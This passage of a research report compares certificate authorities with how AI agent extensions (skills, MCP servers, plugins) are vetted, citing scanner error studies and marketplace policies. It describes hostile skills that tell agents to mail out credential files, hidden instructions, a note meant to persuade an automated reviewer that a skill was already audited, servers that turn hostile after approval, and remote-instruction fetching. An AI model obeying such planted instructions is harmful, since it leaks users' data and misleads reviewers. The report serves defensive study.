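# Who Should Vouch for AI Agent Extensions: Evidence from Certificate Authorities

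## Agent extensions and certificate authorities explained

An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans a task and carries it out by opening files, running commands and calling online services. Users give an agent more abilities by installing extensions, which are third-party add-ons that supply new instructions, code or tools. These often come from publishers the users don't know. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that community marketplaces carry hundreds of thousands of skills, a common kind of extension, and that the major marketplaces require no security review before publication. The security firm Antiy has counted at least 1,184 malicious skills that appeared on a single marketplace, ClawHub (cited in Gao, Liu and He, 2026, *RuntimeTickets*).

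The web had a similar problem in the 1990s. A browser that connects to a bank needs assurance that the server belongs to the bank, and the user has no way to check. Certificate authorities (CAs) came to provide that assurance. They are companies and other organizations that sign statements about who controls which website name, and browser makers decide which CAs to trust. This system has since failed in various ways, mostly in public, and its record is the best available evidence on what happens when organizations vouch at scale for parties they don't know, to users who don't know them.

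### Skills, MCP servers, connectors and plugins

Suppose an accountant at a small firm spends part of every week typing supplier invoices into a ledger. A stranger has published a skill called invoice-reader for this job, and the accountant installs it on the office computer.

A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts. Agent Skills' *Specification*, the published standard for the format, requires only one file in the folder, SKILL.md. The file starts with a name and a description of up to 1,024 characters, followed by instructions in ordinary prose, whose format the standard doesn't restrict. For the invoice-reader skill, the description might be "extracts supplier, amount and due date from PDF invoices and enters them in the ledger". The instructions list the steps, and a second folder holds a small program that extracts the text from a PDF.

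The agent reads all this in stages. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* explains that the agent loads the name and description of every installed skill when it starts up. When the accountant asks it to book an invoice, the model judges from the description that invoice-reader is relevant, opens the full SKILL.md and follows it. If the instructions call for the bundled program, the agent can run it without reading it first. Only the program's output comes back to the model, Li and colleagues note, so the agent may act on a result without seeing how the program produced it.

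Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025 and released it as an open standard that December. Several dozen agent products have adopted it, including GitHub Copilot, Gemini CLI and OpenAI Codex, so one skill can run in many companies' software.

An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared message format that Anthropic released in November 2024. Before MCP, connecting ten AI applications to fifty services could take up to 500 separate integrations. With a shared protocol, each application and service implements the format once. A local MCP server runs on the user's machine, while a remote one runs on somebody else's and the agent reaches it over the internet. The accountant's ledger software might have a remote MCP server with tools for listing suppliers and entering bills.

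The other two words vary by company. Anthropic's *Connectors overview* uses "connector" for an MCP link from its Claude models to an outside service or data source, while OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* uses "app" for much the same thing. A plugin is a bundle that can hold both skills and connectors. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a plugin can also hold hooks, which Anthropic describes as commands that run at set moments, such as after every edit. A publisher could ship invoice-reader and the ledger connector as one plugin, and the accountant would install both with one click.

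### Why an extension usually gets the agent's own access

Li and colleagues describe the problem using two sets. The set *A* contains every action the agent can take, including reading and writing files, making network connections and starting programs. The set *D* contains the actions that a skill's author declares. For invoice-reader, these are reading PDF invoices and writing to the ledger. On the accountant's computer, *A* may include access to clients' tax returns, saved passwords and the firm's mail. The accountant reads and approves *D*, but the approval covers all of *A*, in this session and every later one.

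The gap exists because a skill's instructions are text that the model follows, and no mechanism compares each step with the description. Authors can list tools in an optional field, but the specification marks the field as experimental and does not require agent software to restrict a skill to the listed tools. Claude Code uses the field when it authorises tool use, but Anthropic's kit for building other agents ignores it. Someone deciding whether to install a skill therefore cannot rely on the list.

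Bundled programs do not depend on the model to act. Once started, they run with the rights of the logged-in user. Anthropic says of plugins, "what the plugin runs, it runs as you". *Securing Claude Code plug-ins* (Kapner, 2026) points out that this gives a Claude Code plugin access to the terminal, local files and environment variables (settings in which programs often keep passwords and access keys). It also says that most developers install plugins without reading any of the source code. This is a practitioner's impression, not a survey finding, but users who are not developers probably don't read more.

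How much *A* contains depends on where the agent runs. When a developer calls Claude through Anthropic's programming interface, a skill runs inside a sandbox, a sealed-off environment. In Claude Code, the same skill runs by default with the user's full local rights, though isolation is available as an option. Remote services also limit access. A ChatGPT plugin, for example, cannot use a connected app to reach content beyond the permissions the user granted to that connection. This limit protects less when the permissions are broad. A connection that can edit supplier records can change the bank account number to which the firm sends its payments.

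Extensions used to have less reach. The original ChatGPT plugins, which OpenAI launched in 2023, ran on the publisher's servers, could perform only the operations in a declared list, and went through mandatory review. Li and colleagues attribute their low uptake to the programming skill they required and their inability to express longer procedures. OpenAI shut them down in April 2024. People use the looser formats that followed because they are easier to write and can do more, but this is also why somebody needs to vouch for them.

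### One visit to a bank's website

A hash is a short string computed from a file's bytes. The same bytes always give the same hash, and changing a single character gives a different one, so a hash can name one exact version of a file. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) describes a directory of agents that names each record by its hash.

A digital signature links a file to the person or organisation that signed it. The signer holds a pair of matching keys, one private and one public. The signer computes the hash of a file and combines it with the private key to make the signature. Anyone with the public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed those exact bytes. The chip maker NVIDIA signs the skills it publishes, and NVIDIA's *What Are Agent Skills?* presents the signature as a way to confirm who wrote a skill and that nobody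 has altered it since. The user must already know which public key is NVIDIA's, because an impostor can also make a key pair and produce signatures that verify against its own public key.

A certificate is a signed document that ties a name to a public key. On the web, the name is a domain such as bank.example. The process of getting a certificate begins before any customer visits the site.

1. The bank creates a key pair and asks a CA for a certificate for bank.example.
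2. The CA checks that the applicant controls the domain. In the commonest method at Let's Encrypt, a non-profit CA, the CA issues a token and the applicant places a file containing it at a set address on the site, as Let's Encrypt's *Challenge Types* explains. The CA then fetches the file. Software at both ends does all of this, and Let's Encrypt's *How It Works* gives the removal of human intervention as the purpose of the design.
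3. The CA signs the certificate. It normally keeps its most valuable key, the root key, locked away offline, and signs with a subordinate key instead. An intermediate certificate, which the root key has signed, lets that subordinate key issue certificates on the root's authority.
4. A customer opens bank.example. The bank's server sends its own certificate and the intermediate one, and proves that it holds the matching private key by signing data from that particular connection.
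5. The browser checks the name and the dates. It verifies the signature on the bank's certificate with the intermediate's public key, and the signature on the intermediate certificate with the root's public key.
6. The browser looks for the root in its root store, the list of CAs that the browser or operating system trusts. If the root is there, the page loads. If the chain leads anywhere else, the customer sees a warning.

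A browser trusts a root certificate because the maker of the browser or operating system put it on a list of trusted roots, called a root store. The certificate is signed only by its own CA, so the signature doesn't show that anyone else vouches for it. *Certificate Root Stores* (Purushothaman, Thompson and Abdou, 2022) compared these lists and found 432 root certificates in Microsoft's, 159 in Apple's and 158 in Mozilla's, with only 123 common to all three. The differences had little effect on everyday browsing, since a few CAs issue most certificates and nearly every trusted website certificate in the paper's data worked with all three stores. They matter more for security, because any CA in a store can in principle sign a certificate for any website, including sites that never dealt with it. A single bad entry therefore exposes every visitor who relies on that store.

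Misissuance means signing a certificate that the rules do not allow, whether through error, fraud or intrusion. Revocation means cancelling a certificate before it expires. A transparency log is a public, append-only record of issued certificates that anyone can search for suspicious entries. A root programme is the team and rules that a root store's owner uses to admit, supervise and remove CAs. Its heaviest sanction is distrust, a decision to stop accepting a CA's certificates.

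### Four roles

The same four parties appear in both settings. A publisher releases something. An attestor, a party other than the user, makes an attestation, which is a statement about the release for others to rely on. A platform decides what its software will accept and whose attestations count. A relying party acts on the result.

| Role | On the web | For the invoice skill |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Website owner, such as the bank | The stranger who wrote invoice-reader |
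| Attestor | Certificate authority | Anyone who makes a checkable statement about the skill, such as a reviewer or a scanning company |
| Platform | Browser maker | Maker of the agent software |
| Relying party | Visitor | The accountant, or the firm |

The analogy is inexact in places. On the web, the attestor and the platform are usually different organisations, and the platform can drop an attestor that performs badly. With extensions, one company often does both jobs. Anthropic, for example, reviews the plugins in its own directory. The agent is also a relying party to some extent, alongside the accountant, because it decides when to use an installed skill by reading the publisher's description.

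### Two differences from website certificates

A CA attests a narrow fact, which a machine can check in seconds by looking for the file with the token on the server. The certificate does not show whether the bank is honest, and a swindler who registers a lookalike domain can get a valid certificate for it. Some statements about extensions are equally narrow, such as that a publisher controls a certain name or that a folder has not changed since the publisher signed it. But the accountant wants to know whether invoice-reader is safe, which a token cannot establish.

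Gao and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a skill that drafts a report and mails it to a recipient named in the task. A malicious version keeps every original instruction and adds one to mail the user's credential file to the same approved address. Gao and colleagues conclude that checking the package alone is not enough to distinguish a harmful message from a proper one, because the difference depends on the task and on what is sent. A careful human reader would surely catch such a blunt instruction. The conclusion holds better for instructions that are harmless in one setting and damaging in another. "Attach everything in the client's folder" is fine if the folder holds invoices but causes a serious breach if it also holds tax returns, and a reviewer cannot know what accountants keep in their folders.

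The other difference is that an extension can change after the attestor has looked at it. Li and colleagues observe that approval of a skill applies to the skill's identity, not to a particular version of its contents, so whoever alters the instructions later inherits the original consent. Anthropic says that in its apps, new versions of a plugin from a marketplace or the directory reach the user's account automatically once they sync, "with nothing to accept". It is even harder to ensure that a remote server stays the same. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency, warns that an MCP server the user has already approved can often gain new abilities or new access to data without a fresh approval. It cites a demonstration in which a malicious server presented a harmless instruction at installation and switched to a hostile one after its second use.

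A website's certificate stays accurate when the site's content changes, because it only covers control of the domain name. A statement about what an extension does, however, can become false when someone edits a single line of the extension. Pinning, which fixes an installation to one exact version by its hash, solves this for files on the accountant's computer, but it also delays fixes along with malicious updates. It cannot prevent changes to a program on the publisher's own server or to a file that a skill downloads while it runs.

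An attestation on invoice-reader could therefore mean anything from "this publisher controls this name" to "this version is safe on an accountant's computer", and people who can vouch for the first claim may be unqualified to vouch for the second. The question is who should attest to agent extensions, what they should attest to, and who should supervise them.

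## What today's reviewers and signers claim about an extension

Suppose the accountant finds invoice-reader on a marketplace with a tick beside its name. Depending on the marketplace, the tick could mean any of these things:

- The publisher controls a certain name, such as a GitHub account or a web domain.
- The files have not changed since somebody signed them.
- An automated scan of this version found nothing alarming.
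- A person reviewed the skill.
- The skill behaves well when an agent uses it.

The claims get harder to establish as the list goes on. Software can determine whether a name or signature is genuine, but a scan's result depends on what the scanner looks for, and whether a skill behaves well depends partly on the user's files. A harder claim doesn't include the easier ones, though. A reviewer can approve a skill without knowing who wrote it, and a publisher can sign a skill that nobody has examined. Each of today's schemes covers only some of these claims.

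### Who controls the name

The official MCP Registry, whose backers include Anthropic, GitHub and Microsoft, is a public catalogue of MCP servers. It was still in preview in late November 2026. Each entry gives a server's name, a description and the place to download or reach it. The registry doesn't hold the server's code, and it vouches only for the name.

A publisher can get a name in the MCP Registry by logging in with GitHub. Someone with the account alice can then publish under io.github.alice. To publish under an organisation's name, a person must be an owner of that organisation on GitHub. The registry used to accept any member, but it tightened the rule to stop ordinary members from publishing or overwriting servers in the organisation's name.

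Publishers who have a web domain can use that instead:

1. The publisher creates a key pair.
2. The publisher puts the public key in the domain's DNS records, the settings that tell the internet where a domain's services are, or in a file at a set address on the website.
3. The publisher logs in with a tool that signs the current time with the private key.
4. The registry fetches the public key from the domain and checks the signature. If it verifies, the owner of example.com can publish under com.example.

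This is close to the check that Let's Encrypt makes before it issues a certificate, and it supports the same narrow claim. The claim is even narrower in one respect, because the MCP Registry does not verify that the publisher of a remote server controls the address listed in its entry, which agents will use to reach the server.

The MCP Registry leaves security scanning to the sites that host the code and the marketplaces that copy its entries. Under its moderation policy, users should assume "minimal-to-no moderation". The maintainers remove malware, spam, illegal content and servers that don't work, but they keep servers with bugs or security vulnerabilities. This policy is reasonable for a catalogue meant to supply marketplaces and not agent software directly, but it means that a listing in the registry is not a reason to install a server.

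### Whether the files have changed

NVIDIA's signature on a skill covers every file and subdirectory in the folder. To check it, a user downloads NVIDIA's root certificate, installs a verification program and runs it on the folder. NVIDIA argues that many registries can identify who uploaded something, but far fewer let users verify what they downloaded. The example command in its announcement includes an option to ignore unsigned files, so it would catch an altered file but presumably not an added one. NVIDIA describes its signing as a public experiment, so these details may change.

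NVIDIA's *A Trust Pipeline for Agent Skills* describes signing as the last stage of a longer process. The author writes the skill with a narrow purpose and explicit permissions, and supplies a set of test tasks. A scanner examines the skill, and the author fixes each high-risk finding or records why it is acceptable. Agents then try the skill on the test tasks. The author completes a skill card, a document that lists details such as the owner, licence, intended use and known risks, and then signs the folder. A valid signature therefore links the scan, the test results and the card to one exact set of files.

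The label's main limit is that the skills in NVIDIA's catalogue come from its own product teams, so the publisher and the attestor are the same company. The stranger who wrote invoice-reader could follow the same process, since NVIDIA has published the card template and instructions, but the skill would carry the stranger's signature, not NVIDIA's.

### What a clean scan covers

NVIDIA's scanner, SkillSpector, checks for ordinary software risks such as vulnerable dependencies, suspicious scripts and code that reads passwords. It also checks for risks specific to agents, including hidden instructions and mismatches between a skill's declared purpose and what its files do.

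ClawHub, the marketplace for the agent OpenClaw, has relied on scanning more than any other directory here. It began with VirusTotal, a service that checks files for known malware. According to OpenClaw's announcement of the partnership, ClawHub packed each new skill into a ZIP file, computed its hash and looked the hash up in VirusTotal's database. If VirusTotal had no analysis of the file, ClawHub uploaded it. A language model then read the whole package, starting from SKILL.md, and summarised what the code did. ClawHub automatically approved skills that the model judged benign, put a warning on suspicious ones and blocked malicious ones from download. It repeated the scans daily. OpenClaw also told users in the announcement that "a clean scan doesn't mean a skill is safe", and pointed out that a harmful instruction in plain language won't trigger a virus signature.

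ClawHub has since changed these checks. In September 2026, OpenClaw's *Security Audits* page still listed VirusTotal, but only as "telemetry" that did not replace the marketplace's own analysis. By 25 November, VirusTotal was no longer among the three components listed, which were SkillSpector, the A.I.G scanner from the Chinese company Tencent, and a risk analysis by ClawHub's own system, ClawScan.

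ClawScan checks whether a skill's name, summary, requested access and contents fit together as a user would expect. A skill that needs a password is not suspect if its purpose explains why. The audit then reports a status and a risk level. The status (Pass, Review, Warn or Malicious) indicates how the user should react. The risk level (low, medium or high) describes how much power the skill has when used as intended. Even if invoice-reader contains nothing harmful, it might well get "Review" with medium risk because it changes records in a ledger. A Pass means that the audit found "no visible issue above low risk". ClawHub leaves low-confidence findings out of the public summary.

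The value of a Pass depends on the scanners, which seldom agree. *ClawHub Security Signals* compared the results of VirusTotal, SkillSpector and a rule-based scanner on 67,453 skill versions from the marketplace. All three flagged only 0.69% of the skills, and 81.9% of the flagged skills were flagged by just one scanner. Some disagreement is expected, since VirusTotal looks for known malware while SkillSpector warns about what a skill might lead an agent to do. The comparison measured disagreement, not how many skills were malicious, so it doesn't establish which scanner was right. But users learn little from a "scanned and clean" label unless the marketplace also names the scanner, and the label's meaning changes if the marketplace switches scanners.

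### What the human reviewers check

Anthropic gives connectors one of three labels. "Custom" means the user added the connector and Anthropic hasn't reviewed it. When a publisher submits a connector to the directory, Anthropic automatically scans it for compliance with its policy and, by default, lists it as "Community". Some connectors later undergo "Verified" review, in which reviewers run a functional test of each tool. Publishers can't apply for this review, because an automatic assessment selects connectors that look highly useful to Claude users.

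The checkmark on a Verified connector means that its tools worked and that it met the directory's policy at the time of review. Anthropic says that verification "isn't a security audit", though a user could easily take the checkmark for a statement about security. The publisher still runs the server and can change the tools after the review. Anthropic also selects connectors for verification by how useful they are, not how dangerous, so a little-used connector with access to a firm's bank details could stay at Community indefinitely. Once a user connects it, its tools get the same access as any other connector's.

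For plugins, Anthropic first checks with GitHub that the publisher's account can upload changes to the plugin's repository, which is again a check on control of a name. It then validates and scans each version. A version can pass, fail or wait for a reviewer, who reads it and decides whether to clear it. By default, a reviewer also publishes each version that passes, but Anthropic can let a publisher's later versions go live without this step. Whether a person at Anthropic sees an update therefore depends on the scan result and the plugin's publishing setting.

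The rules behind these checks require more than working software. Anthropic bans hidden or encoded instructions and software that directs Claude to fetch further instructions from elsewhere. It also requires descriptions to match precisely what the software does. Publishers accept these conditions, but that doesn't mean every listed extension has been found to meet them.

OpenAI has taken outside submissions since December 2025, when it published OpenAI's *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* (2025). Its directory now lists plugins, and OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* describes these steps:

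1. The publisher verifies an identity, either as an individual or as a business. The directory displays the name that goes with it.
2. The publisher uploads the plugin. Software checks its description and scans any skills inside.
3. If the plugin uses a remote MCP server, the publisher places a token on the server's domain or a parent domain. OpenAI's software then connects to the server and scans its tools.
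4. For a plugin with a server, the publisher also supplies a test account, five cases in which the plugin should act, three in which it should not, and a video.
5. The review team approves or rejects the plugin. If it approves, the publisher chooses when to release it.

Unlike the MCP Registry, the token ties the publisher to the server's address as well as to a name. The identity check also goes further than anything at ClawHub or in the registry. According to OpenAI's *Submit plugins* in August 2026, reviewers compare the verified identity with the website, support contact and privacy policy in the listing. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* require each tool's description to match what the tool does, and reviewers can reject a plugin whose behaviour is unclear from the description. The directory doesn't accept plugins with hooks, the automatic commands that Claude Code plugins can contain.

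After release, OpenAI scans the server every day. Changes that pass go live without another submission. If a scan flags a change to an existing tool, the previously approved version stays in use, and new tools stay unavailable until OpenAI approves them. The scan compares each tool's published description and settings. The code stays on the publisher's server, where it can change while the description stays the same.

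If the stranger submitted invoice-reader on its own, it would get less attention, because a plugin that contains only skills needs no test account or test cases. It would still go through the scans and the review team, but the reviewers would have no expected results to test it against.

### Evidence about behaviour

NVIDIA comes closest to making a claim about how a skill behaves. In the last test in its pipeline before release, agents in a sandbox attempt the same tasks with and without the skill. NVIDIA scores each run on correctness, security, discoverability, effectiveness and efficiency, and publishes the differences with a verdict. It doesn't consider a skill ready for release unless the skill improves the agent's work, even if it scores well on security.

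This evidence is useful, and stronger than a reviewer's note that the tools responded, but it covers only the tasks in the test, which the skill's author supplies. A similar test of invoice-reader could show that an agent enters amounts more accurately with the skill than without it, but not what happens when the folder also holds tax returns.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, is at the other extreme. Its agent software, Harness, had 1.54 million daily users in early November 2026 and has about 35,000 third-party plugins, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek plans official plugin marketplace as Harness daily users reach 1.54 million* (2026). The company plans an official marketplace and better plugin security, but the plans reported so far include no review rules. For now, the "Community plugins" link on DeepSeek's Harness page leads to a GitHub topic tag, which repository owners apply themselves.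 Users can also add third-party plugin indexes through an experimental feature, according to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西's *DeepSeek Harness不可错过的12款神器！还有崔添翼推荐的* (2026). Neither route involves a check by DeepSeek that could count as an attestation.

| Scheme, late 2026 | What it claims | Who checks | What it doesn't claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official MCP Registry | The publisher controls the GitHub account or domain in the server's name | Registry software | That the code is safe, or that the publisher controls the remote address |
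| Anthropic connector, Community | The connector passed a basic screening | Anthropic's software | That anyone reviewed it in depth |
| Anthropic connector, Verified | The tools worked and met the policy at the time of review | Anthropic's reviewers | That it passed a security audit, or that the tools will stay the same |
| Anthropic plugin directory | The publisher can change the repository, and this version passed a scan or a reviewer cleared it | Anthropic's software, with reviewers for some versions | That a person read every version |
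| NVIDIA-verified skill | NVIDIA scanned, tested and documented this folder, and the signed files are unchanged | NVIDIA, for its own skills | That the skill is harmless outside the tested tasks |
| ClawHub audit, Pass | No visible issue above low risk | ClawScan, with scanners from NVIDIA and Tencent | That the skill is free of risk |
| OpenAI plugin directory | A verified person or business published the plugin, and it passed scans and review | OpenAI's software and reviewers | That anyone examined the code on a remote server |
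| DeepSeek community plugins | Nothing yet | Nobody at DeepSeek | Any of the above |

### Three grades of website certificate

Website certificates also come in grades, but all of them concern identity. For a domain-validated certificate, the CA checks only that the applicant controls the domain. For an organisation-validated certificate, it also checks that the request comes from a legal organisation, and puts the organisation's name in the certificate. Extended validation (EV) uses a stricter version of that check. According to *The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019), the EV process takes days or weeks, and website owners pay a premium for it.

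In return, browsers used to show the company's legal name beside an EV site's web address, often in green. A main purpose of the certificate, according to the industry's guidelines, was to tell customers which business ran the site, and a secondary one was to fight phishing. Under the guidelines, EV was not meant to show that the company was honest or safe to deal with. The most expensive certificate therefore still belongs with the claims about names, at the top of the list that opened this section. OpenAI's business verification is its nearest equivalent for extensions.

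### Why browsers stopped displaying the company name

In 2017, as a test, the security researcher Ian Carroll registered a company called "Stripe, Inc" in Kentucky and bought an EV certificate for it. The payment processor Stripe is a separate company incorporated in Delaware. Willison (2017), in *Extended Validation is Broken*, gives the cost as $100 for the company and $77 for the certificate. Carroll spent less than an hour on the whole process, according to a passage quoted in Bram.us' *Extended Validation Is Broken* (2018). Safari hid the web address and displayed only "Stripe, Inc", so an attacker would not even have needed a convincing domain.

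The CA had not made a mistake, because Carroll's company existed and its name was "Stripe, Inc". Comodo had issued the certificate and revoked it in March 2018, according to Sectigo's *On Comodo CA's Recent Revocation of an SSL Certificate for Kentucky-based Stripe*. By April another CA had issued a certificate for the same Kentucky company. Hardeman (2018) complained about this on Mozilla's security mailing list, and Ryan Sleevi replied there that the certificate fully complied with the EV guidelines.

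CAs could make such lookalikes harder to obtain. DigiCert (2018) checked each EV request against the certificates it had already issued and contacted the existing holder if the names matched. It conceded that the process needed to be better defined and that the researchers could legitimately get their certificates. A CA that checks only its own records also misses companies whose certificates came from another CA. Lookalikes are possible because company names are unique only within a jurisdiction, and few customers know where Stripe is incorporated.

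A lookalike name matters less if users don't read the name. Thompson and colleagues, all at Google, tested whether seeing the company name affected how Chrome users behaved. They switched off the EV display for a random 1% of users of the standard release and compared them with another 1% who kept it. Most of the data came from 15 to 28 January 2019, with millions of browsers in each group. If the name helped people decide whom to trust, users who no longer saw it should have been more cautious on EV sites. They might have left sooner, submitted fewer forms, downloaded fewer files or let the browser fill in their card details less often.

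Most of these measures did not change. People who saw the company name were more likely to click on it and open the panel of connection details. Among 20 of the most visited EV sites, one had slightly fewer visits when the name was missing. In surveys of more than 1,800 people in the United States and Britain, Thompson and colleagues also found no evidence that the EV display in Chrome or Safari affected how comfortable people felt logging in.

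The paper sets out the experiment's limits. It simulated a fake site that was perfect except for the missing company name, and a missing name might help more on a site with an obviously wrong address. The data would not have shown some reactions, such as entering a throwaway password. Google was also testing a feature of its own browser at a time when it wanted fewer positive security symbols. Even so, customers most need the company name when the copy is perfect, and with groups this large, a substantial effect on the measured behaviour would have been hard to miss.

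Apple removed the company name from Safari in 2018. In August 2019, *Upcoming Change to Chrome's Identity Indicators* (O'Brien, 2019) announced that Chrome 77 would move the name into the panel behind the lock icon. Chromium's *EV UI Moving to Page Info* gives three reasons: the display did not protect users as intended, took up space and could present "actively confusing company names". It also acknowledges that no single study proves the display completely ineffective. Firefox followed with version 70, and *Intent to Ship* (Hofmann, 2019) cited serious doubts that users notice when a positive sign is absent.

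CAs, which sold the certificates, objected. Sectigo's *Root Causes 32* (2019) cites research from two universities that found much less crime on sites with EV certificates. This is compatible with the Chrome result. Criminals may avoid a certificate that costs money and requires a registered company, so the certificate can be a good sign about a site even though customers don't notice when it is missing. The browsers changed how they displayed EV certificates, which remained valid.

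Like the company name, the checkmark on a Verified connector only protects an accountant who notices when it is missing. Thompson and colleagues recommend active warnings, such as full-page ones, over passive signs of approval. Anthropic comes closer to this with Community connectors. Before a user connects one, Claude shows a reminder that nobody has reviewed it in depth. A platform can go further and have its software refuse any extension without the required attestation, so that protection doesn't depend on what the accountant notices.

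## Why an approved extension can still do harm

A platform that refuses unattested extensions protects the accountant only if the attestation describes what the agent runs. A reviewer examines specific files on one day, but the agent may follow their instructions months later. The reviewer may have missed something hostile in the files. The skill may tell the agent to fetch more instructions from a web page, and the page's owner may have rewritten them since the review. Someone may have taken over the publisher's repository, the online folder that holds the files. Or the agent may have installed a different version from the one the reviewer approved.

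Much of the evidence for these failures comes from companies that sell protection against them: AIR, Palo Alto Networks, Snyk, Zenity and VirusTotal's owner, Google. Outsiders can check some of it, because it includes file hashes and traces in public repositories, but the counts of affected agents come from the companies themselves.

### The check misses hostile content

VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) draws on 35,878 skills that people submitted to the service, of which VirusTotal classed 6,637 as malicious. People don't submit skills at random, so this proportion is a poor guide to how common malicious skills are in marketplaces. Of the malicious skills, 62% had no malicious code. The harmful part was an instruction in plain language, the kind that OpenClaw had warned a virus scan would miss.

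In most of the malicious skills, anyone who opened the files could read the harmful step, even if its author had worded it to look routine. In 90 skills (1.4%), the author had hidden the instruction so that a person viewing the page might miss it but the agent would still read it. VirusTotal treats this figure as a lower bound and advises reviewers to read the raw file, not the formatted page. In one of the 90, the author also included a note telling automated reviewers that an audit had already found the skill safe. A language model that scans a skill has to read the attacker's text, so the attacker can use that text to try to persuade the model to approve the skill.

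Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, examined ClawHub between February and May 2026, when the marketplace was screening skills with VirusTotal and its own ClawScan, and found five harmful skills that ClawHub had not blocked. Three installed programs that steal data from Macs, and one of these came in a form that many scanners do not process. The fourth, money-radar, posed as a financial adviser and steered users to links that earned its publisher a commission. The fifth, letssendit, had agents pool cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet so that the operator could buy a new token at the lowest price before allocating any to the agents.

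ClawHub's audit showed "Pass" for one of the data-stealing skills until mid-May, although the skill used the same lure as more than 300 skills in an earlier campaign. OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. The five cases show that hostile skills got through, but not how often, and ClawHub has since added NVIDIA's scanner. The two financial skills would probably be hard for any scanner to identify as hostile, because a legitimate financial skill might also recommend a product or make a payment.

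### Scanning 100,000 skills

Even a fairly accurate scanner makes many mistakes on a large marketplace. Suppose a marketplace has 100,000 skills, of which 1% are hostile, and its scanner catches 90% of the hostile skills and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones.

- Of the 1,000 hostile skills, the scanner catches 900 and misses 100.
- Of the 99,000 harmless skills, it flags 4,950.

The scanner therefore flags 5,850 skills, and about 85% of these alarms are false. Someone has to examine all of them to find the 900 hostile skills, or the marketplace will block thousands of honest publishers. The scan does reduce the share of hostile skills, from one in 100 to about one in 940 among those that pass, but 100 hostile skills now carry the marketplace's approval.

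In *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured the error rates of four scanners that marketplaces use and two that they don't, on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. Most of the scanners can work with a language model, and the researchers tested each of these with three models. The table applies some of the error rates to the same imaginary marketplace of 100,000 skills.

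| Scanner | Hostile skills missed | Harmless skills flagged | Missed, of 1,000 | False alarms, of 99,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration above | 10% | 5% | 100 | 4,950 |
| Cisco's skill-scanner, with Qwen3.6 | 4.9% | 17.8% | 49 | about 17,600 |
| NVIDIA's SkillSpector, with GPT-5.4 | 5.8% | 22.2% | 58 | about 22,000 |
| Tencent's A.I.G, with GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 8.5% | 139 | about 8,400 |
| ClawHub's own rule-based filter | 92.6% | 0% | 926 | 0 |
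| skill-vetter, with Qwen3.6 (no marketplace uses it) | 7.0% | 6.3% | 70 | about 6,200 |

The assumed 5% false alarm rate was therefore too favorable to the scanners. Only ClawHub's filter had a lower rate, and it missed nearly everything it should have flagged. Using more computation didn't help either. Among the combinations that used a language model, those that processed more text were, if anything, slightly less accurate.

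The assumption that 1% of skills are hostile may also be wrong. Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* reports 76 confirmed malicious payloads among 3,984 skills, or about 1.9%. At least eight confirmed malicious skills were still on ClawHub when Snyk published, according to the study's *Technical Report* (2026). A larger survey that Yang and colleagues cite confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380, or 0.16%. When Yang and colleagues reviewed those 157, they agreed that 95 were malicious. At a rate of 0.16%, the scanner in the illustration would raise about 35 false alarms for every hostile skill it caught.

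Results from ClawHub suggest that false alarms are common. Yang and colleagues collected SkillSpector's published reports on 84,560 ClawHub skills and found that it advised against installing 45.8% of them. Some of these warnings are about careless design rather than malice, so they aren't all mistakes. But users who see warnings on nearly half of all skills will soon start ignoring them.

#### Why scanners get it wrong

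Yang and colleagues also examined the errors and found that the most common reason for a false alarm was access to passwords, access keys or local settings, which accounted for 36% of the findings examined. One scanner blocked a phone-call skill for sending its access key to the service that had issued it, although this is how logging in normally works. Invoice-reader could be blocked for the same reason, since it has to log in to the ledger.

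Tencent's scanner missed hostile skills 412 times across the three language models. In 324 of these cases, it had found the harmful behaviour, but a later stage dismissed the finding as harmless or outside the scanner's scope. Some of these errors can be fixed. Yang and colleagues rewrote skill-vetter's instructions to address the errors they had found, and its average accuracy score rose in eight of nine test settings.

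A scanner's error rates also depend heavily on the skills in the test. In *MaliciousSkillBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined public collections into a set of 9,740 skills, then trained simple text classifiers on some of the collections and tested them on others. The best classifier caught 95.6% of the malicious skills from unfamiliar collections, but it also flagged 62.4% of the harmless ones. The ready-made scanners that raised few false alarms caught only a small fraction of the malicious skills, and no detector in the study did well on both measures.

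Good results usually come from narrower tests. *SkillScreen* (2026) describes a trained model that can catch 99% of malicious skills on one benchmark, with false alarms on 6.6% of harmless ones (uncertainty range 2.4% to 13.5%). *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) presents a scanner that caught 250 of 270 malicious skills with no false alarms. However, the researchers had generated the harmless skills to contain nothing malicious, and the paper acknowledges that real skills, which often run programs and use the network, would be a harder test.

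A scanner's measured accuracy also depends on which alerts count. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) treated a skill as flagged if Cisco's scanner raised even one alert. By that rule, the scanner caught 73 of 80 malicious skills but also flagged 33 of 60 harmless ones (55%). That false-alarm rate is about three times what Yang and colleagues measured when they ran the same scanner with a language model and counted only its more serious findings. A marketplace that advertises a scanner's accuracy should therefore also state the test set and the rule for blocking a skill.

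### The instructions change after the check

A perfect scan of the files would still miss instructions that the agent fetches later. AIR showed this in June 2026 with a harmless test skill called brand-landingpage, which offered to build web pages with a Google design tool. The skill contained no malicious code, but it sent the agent to an outside web page that AIR controlled.

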